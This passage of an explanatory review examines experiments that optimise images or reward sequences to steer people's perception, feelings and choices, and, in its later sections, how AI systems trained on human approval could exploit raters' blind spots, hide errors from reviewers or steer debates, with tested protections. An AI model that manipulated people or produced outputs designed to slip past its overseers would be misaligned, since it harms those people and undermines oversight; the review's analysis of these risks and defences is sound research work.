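Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. Taken literally, these formulas hardly narrow the search. With 600 images, each starts with a score of 1/600. The score of an image with a similarity of 0.8 would rise to about 0.08, making that image only about 8% more likely than the others to be drawn again. Because the similarity can't exceed 1, even the best image could become at most about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a neglected one. The program probably does more, since the researchers also mention using a standardised term in the code and multiplying the probabilities of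 good images by a constant. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 made almost no difference to their results.

A second version of MindPilot creates new images. It mixes the CLIP descriptions of two high-scoring images and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the mixture. A Gaussian process estimates which change to the description would raise the score, and the search adjusts the description in that direction. The search also keeps the two original images and adds some unused ones from the collection, so that it doesn't narrow too early to one kind of image.

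Much of the testing replaced live participants with networks that predict a person's EEG from an image. Their predictions correlated with real EEG at about 0.33, compared with a lower noise-ceiling estimate of 0.39. In one test of the EEG-guided search, the final images scored 0.71 for similarity to the target, compared with 0.57 with random guidance and 0.78 when the search used the target image itself. EEG features can therefore guide this kind of search, but the comparison with random guidance doesn't apply to the emotion task, which didn't use EEG to choose images.

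### Matching a remembered picture

Ten participants did the live EEG task. Each spent a minute memorising a target image that the computer had picked from 200. They then saw other images for five seconds each and rated how similar each was to the target, from 0 to 1. The computer used their EEG responses to choose what to show next.

The ratings rose over ten steps, and images with higher EEG scores tended to get higher ratings. Li and colleagues describe the performance as moderate. They left four of the ten participants out of the correlations across participants because of poor recordings, and they acknowledge that the study records contain no numerical rule for excluding them. With six people left, that choice could have changed the correlations considerably.

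If the result holds up, it shows that EEG carries some information about whether a picture resembles one the viewer has in mind. It doesn't bear on whether a search can change how the viewer feels.

### Ten people and more pleasant pictures

In the separate emotion task, participants saw each image for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The collection contained 127 images, mostly from a database that draws on IAPS and similar sets, and the system could also generate new ones. The search was designed to raise the ratings, and their average rose from 0.45 at the first step to 0.60 at the tenth.

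Selecting pictures that people generally find pleasant could produce a rise of this size. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages in *Still feeling it* are 0.19 for unpleasant pictures, 0.48 for neutral ones and 0.69 for pleasant ones. An equal mixture of the three would average 0.45, the level at which MindPilot's participants started. Showing only the pleasant pictures would raise the average to 0.69 without using any information about the viewer. This comparison is rough because the participants, pictures and instructions were different, but a search that only avoided pictures of wounds and snakes could easily account for the whole increase.

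The ratings might also have risen for reasons unrelated to the choice of images. Li and colleagues told participants the goals of the study beforehand, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People may also relax during a session, or react less to unpleasant pictures after seeing several.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.71 between the search's predicted ratings and one participant's actual ratings, so the search had learned something about which images this person would rate highly. It could have learned much the same from anyone else, because people largely agree about which pictures are pleasant. Li and colleagues say that their models don't yet deal with differences between people.

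A series of randomly chosen pictures would reveal any general drift in the ratings. A second search that tried to lower the ratings would be more informative. If participants didn't know which search was which, and their ratings rose in one and fell in the other, neither drift nor a wish to please could explain the difference. To test whether the pictures were tailored to each person, a study would also need to compare participants' ratings of the pictures found for them with their ratings of pictures found for others, and of the pictures with the best average ratings.

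Even with all these controls, success would show only that a search can make someone feel better or worse. Amusement, relief and affection are all at the same end of the scale, so a search that maximises the rating can't target one in particular.

### Modelling one person's amygdala

In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel fitted a separate encoding model to each of 20 people, using brain scans recorded while they watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. The models took their features from EmoNet, a network trained to sort scenes into 20 emotion categories.

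For each person, the researchers then generated four or five images to maximise the predicted response of the amygdala, and others for its subregions. They tested the images on the models, not on people, so the results show only that the search could control the models' predictions. The models were weak, with an average correlation of about 0.05 between predicted and measured amygdala activity, compared with 0.22 in the early visual areas. A correlation of 0.05 explains about 0.25% of the variation, although noise in the scans would keep the figure low even for a perfect model.

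Jang and Kragel also fed the models pictures from IAPS and OASIS. Predicted responses rose slightly with the average pleasantness rating and showed no clear relationship with arousal. But among unpleasant pictures, the more unpleasant ones produced larger predictions, so an image that maximises the prediction could be very pleasant or very unpleasant. Because the ratings were averages from other people, the comparison doesn't show whether a model fitted to Anna predicts her feelings any better than a model fitted to someone else.

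NeuroVolve's amygdala test did show synthetic images to people, but it used a model averaged over eight people and measured brain responses, not feelings.

### A spider, or a change nobody can see

An experimenter can frighten someone who is afraid of spiders by showing them a photograph of one. The image is tailored to that person, since it would leave many others unmoved, and the experimenter can find it by asking one question instead of running hundreds of trials. But it doesn't fool the viewer, who sees correctly what the picture shows and knows why they are afraid. The images in MindPilot's emotion task also worked through their visible content, and the search set no limit on how much the pixels could change.

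For emotions, the counterpart of an adversarial perturbation would be a change to an image that alters what the viewer feels, without the viewer being able to say what has changed. Suppose Anna looks at a photograph of a meadow with a faint pattern added to it. She still calls it a meadow and can't tell it from the original, but it makes her uneasy, and she thinks the meadow is the cause. She is wrong about the cause, and in that sense she has been fooled, although the feeling itself can't be right or wrong in the way that the answer "crab" can.

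There is some reason to think such an effect is possible. Jang and Kragel's models predicted larger amygdala responses to pictures with more fine detail, even after allowing for how pleasant and arousing people found the pictures. A perturbation can add fine detail without changing what a picture shows. However, this relationship comes from model predictions for ordinary pictures, and a larger amygdala response may not change what anyone feels.

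A test would need two parts. Anna would first try to pick out the altered version from a pair, and should succeed only about half the time. She would then rate the original and altered versions of many photographs, mixed in random order, without knowing which was which. The same perturbations turned upside down would serve as a control.

A subtle change in feeling would take a long time to detect. Suppose Anna's ratings of the same picture vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the perturbation shifts them by 0.02. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, she would have to rate about 880 photographs in both versions, which would take nearly two and a half hours at five seconds a rating. She would have to rate only about 16 photographs in both versions if the shift were 0.15, as large as the rise in MindPilot's emotion task.

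## What would deliberate manipulation of one observer require?

The optimised images described so far worked on people who had agreed to look at whatever they were shown and answer a set question. Someone trying to manipulate a particular person would usually lack that agreement, and none of these experiments tested an unwitting viewer. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which a trained program steered people towards one of two options 70% of the time, with no earlier data about them.

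### In the laboratory and outside it

The published results depended on four conditions, although few experiments needed all of them.

| Condition | In the experiments | In ordinary viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the display | Often a fixed viewing time, sometimes a fixed distance | People zoom in, move, and look again |
| A known set of answers | Usually two to ten options | People can say anything, or nothing |
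| Data about the person, for tailored images | Hundreds of answers, or hours of scanning | Clicks and viewing times, mostly for pictures that nobody chose as a test |
| Cooperation | Volunteers who kept looking and answering | People get bored, look away, and ask others |

Veerabadran and colleagues did without two of these, since their participants used their own screens with no time limit and the search used no data about them. The effect was only a few percentage points, and to measure it they had to make people choose between two versions of the same picture. Elsayed and Mozer, two members of the team, add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Outside an experiment, someone who feels that way can decline to choose.

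Tailoring images to one person takes more cooperation. Wei and colleagues needed hundreds of answers from each participant. They also excluded people who did badly on easy digits, which a manipulator couldn't do with a target who wasn't paying attention.

Some ordinary viewing does resemble an experiment, though. People scrolling through a feed may see each picture for less than a second and choose from a few standard responses, such as liking it or skipping it. A bias of 2 percentage points would change 20,000 of a million evenly balanced choices, but if one person made 100 such choices, it would change only two, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Veerabadran and colleagues are concerned that these perturbations can alter human perception, but they didn't directly test the practical implications.

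### Steering choices through feedback

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) optimised a sequence of events instead of a single image. They first trained a small network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results of those choices. This network had the same role as a guide model for images. It had three to ten internal units, depending on the task, according to the paper's supplement.

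A second network, the adversary, then learned by playing against the first, which simulated a person. The adversary earned a point whenever it got the simulated person to act as intended. Training it on real people would have taken far too long.

In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when a choice paid off. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, a limit comparable to a pixel budget, and it could not misreport the result. As each new participant played, the first network tracked their choices, and the adversary used that network's internal state to assign the next reward.

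The participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary tended to assign rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to pick it, so the player didn't see most of them.

| Task | People used to train the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | Target square chosen 70% of the time |
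| Press a key for common shapes, but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | 232 | 209 and 155 | One adversary earned more for itself, and another made the two players' earnings more equal |

In the second task, the adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones near the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. It received no information about the person playing, so the extra errors came entirely from a weakness that people share. In the investment task, the selfish adversary repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply, as human swindlers have long done.

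In the first task, the adversary used information about the individual, but only what it could learn during the 100 choices. The model was built from other people's data. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report testing how much tracking the individual's choices mattered, which could be done by giving one participant the sequence of rewards that the adversary had chosen for another.

A later competition with almost the same task gives a rough answer. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe an entry they wrote by hand. It placed rewards on the target square in a regular, easily noticed pattern, and stopped the pattern whenever the participant tried the other square. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. The best rival entry, a fixed schedule that ignored participants' choices, scored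 about 5 percentage points less. The fixed schedule therefore produced about three quarters of the bias without any information about the person.

The hand-written rule also did about as well as the trained adversary, which suggests that a good idea about human psychology can replace the machine learning. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes instead that engineering based on quantitative models was the most successful way to shape behaviour in its task.

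The participants' preference for the target square was a reasonable response to selected evidence, because that square really had paid better in the rewards they saw. In that sense they weren't fooled, but the preference still cost them money. With the hand-written rule, people who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports that people learn more from credible feedback, but that would not protect them here, because every reward shown was genuine.

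Participants in both experiments chose repeatedly between the same two options for a cent at a time. Interventions outside the laboratory usually have much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correction for unpublished results, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for their own rule.

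### Human judges as the target of a search

Developers train many AI systems by asking people to rate or compare outputs, then making highly rated outputs more likely. Some AI safety researchers worry that this amounts to an adversarial search, with the human judge in place of the classifier. If the search finds outputs that people wrongly approve of, their ratings will train the system to produce more of them. The same people may then miss the problem when they check the finished system.

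In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the nearly identical pairs, worries that an AI system could use his online history to tailor video, sound and text to his brain. He fears this material could make him addicted, outraged or eager to buy a product. He presents the image experiments as a hint that such control might be possible.

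He also asked his audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the perturbed one. That is roughly a 60–40 split, but he used only one pair of images, and people could see how others voted. The scenario he fears also relies on content that viewers would see and understand, so a faint pattern that shifts people's choice between two pictures is only indirect evidence for it.

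*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses machines that learn to judge whether an action looks good. Such a machine might judge nearly every ordinary action correctly and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search, because the search may reach unusual actions that the machine misjudges. The essay describes Gaziv and colleagues' results as somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that adversarial training can bring a network's judgements close to human ones.

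In the comments, Wei Dai draws a less comforting lesson from the same results, that human labels are not a safe standard for training the machine if people can be misled too. He adds that adversarial training requires a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every altered input. Researchers can assume that a photograph keeps its original label after small changes, but nobody has an equivalent rule for deciding whether an unfamiliar plan is good.

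More recent work is mainly about errors in reviewing rather than perception. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI agents that do safety research are trained for human approval, the remaining errors tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

As an invented example, suppose a system makes 100 errors, half of them easy to spot and half hard. Reviewers catch 95% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, so they miss 42.5 in total. If training removes every error they caught, those 42.5 remain, and 40 of them are hard. Reviewers would then catch only about 24% of the system's errors, down from 57.5%, although the system makes fewer errors overall. If the system instead learned to replace each caught error with a hard one, it would still make 100 errors, and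 reviewers would miss about 78. The danger therefore depends partly on whether training corrects errors or only hides them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, examines a similar problem in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. People may be wrong about very few of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards those questions. It proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overturn a small share of the human answers, so that the claim wins only if its argument survives those changes. It is unclear whether that share should apply to ordinary questions or to the strange ones the debaters choose.

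### How much do the image experiments add?

The image experiments support one step of the argument, because a search using only networks found inputs that people misjudge. The effect was large with robustified models but about 2 points with the subtlest perturbations, where people usually still named the original object. People who check AI systems mostly read text, code or records of actions, and they can often take their time. None of the experiments tested whether misjudged images lead to a badly trained system.

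Manipulators also have easier methods. Someone who wants Anna to believe a crab was on the beach can edit a crab into the photograph or write a false caption. In the experiment by Szymanek and colleagues, telling people to expect more walking figures made them report more. A faint perturbation would be worth using only if the image had to pass as unaltered.

People make many ordinary mistakes that training could exploit, so the broader concern about judges doesn't depend on faint patterns. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions. Committees of three were right on only 62.5% of the items, even though nobody had optimised the material to fool them.

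### Which protections have been tested?

**Longer viewing** is the only obvious protection that researchers have tested on people looking at optimised images. It helps less than one might expect, because the nearly identical pairs swayed people even with no time limit, and perturbations from robustified models were about as disruptive at 800 milliseconds as at 100. Nobody has reported whether the strongest targeted images still work when people can study them for a minute. Longer viewing may also be impractical for people supervising AI systems, because these systems act at a pace and scale that Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe as a formidable challenge in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

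Using several independent judges would protect well against an image tailored to one person, but poorly against one that exploits a sensitivity the judges share. The table shows how often a majority would give the target answer in a two-way choice if each judge answered independently.

| Chance that a judge gives the target answer | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
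| 60% for everyone | 60% | 65% | 73% | 98% |
| 52% for everyone | 52% | 53% | 55% | 66% |
| 60% for Anna, 10% for everyone else | 60% (Anna) | 12% | 0.3% | almost never |

Voting removes chance errors, so a small bias that everyone shares becomes more visible in the result. A bias of 2 points matters only when the judges are otherwise evenly divided, but that is when developers are most likely to ask for more judges. UK AISI lists giving confident raters more weight as a possible refinement and an open question. This might help against subtle perturbations, because people feel they are guessing when they judge those images. It would help less against strong ones, since people's confidence tends to follow their answer, whatever caused it.

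Judges would be more useful if they made different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that errors by people and an AI model were less correlated (0.41) than errors by two AI models (0.60). On 12.7% of items, the human committee was right and one of the models was wrong. But when raters had that model's help, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so their judgements were no longer independent of the model's. The comparison was not randomised. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that people judging an AI system that is usually right are hard to help.

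**Random image transformations**, such as shifting, rotating or blurring a picture before anyone sees it, might disrupt a perturbation, but none of these studies tested them as a defence for people. Small shifts and rotations seem unlikely to help, because Veerabadran and colleagues designed their perturbations to survive them and still swayed participants. Blur may work better. The LessWrong essay suggests squinting at Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, or standing far from the screen, to see how similar the altered versions are. This is only an informal observation, and blur also removes detail that a viewer may need to judge the picture.

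Limits on collecting a person's responses would make tailoring harder, particularly for methods that need hundreds of answers or a brain scan. They wouldn't stop anyone from using a model of people in general, which was enough to produce Gaziv and colleagues' images and the extra errors in Dezfouli and colleagues' second task. A ban on keeping records wouldn't have stopped the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' first task either, because the adversary needed only the choices the participant was making at the time.

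*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that, when human ratings are used in training, developers check approval against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the system. For photographs, the unaltered original could provide such a check. A developer could mix altered pictures with known originals into the raters' work and count how often the alteration changes the label, though this would reveal only the kinds of alteration the developer thought to include.
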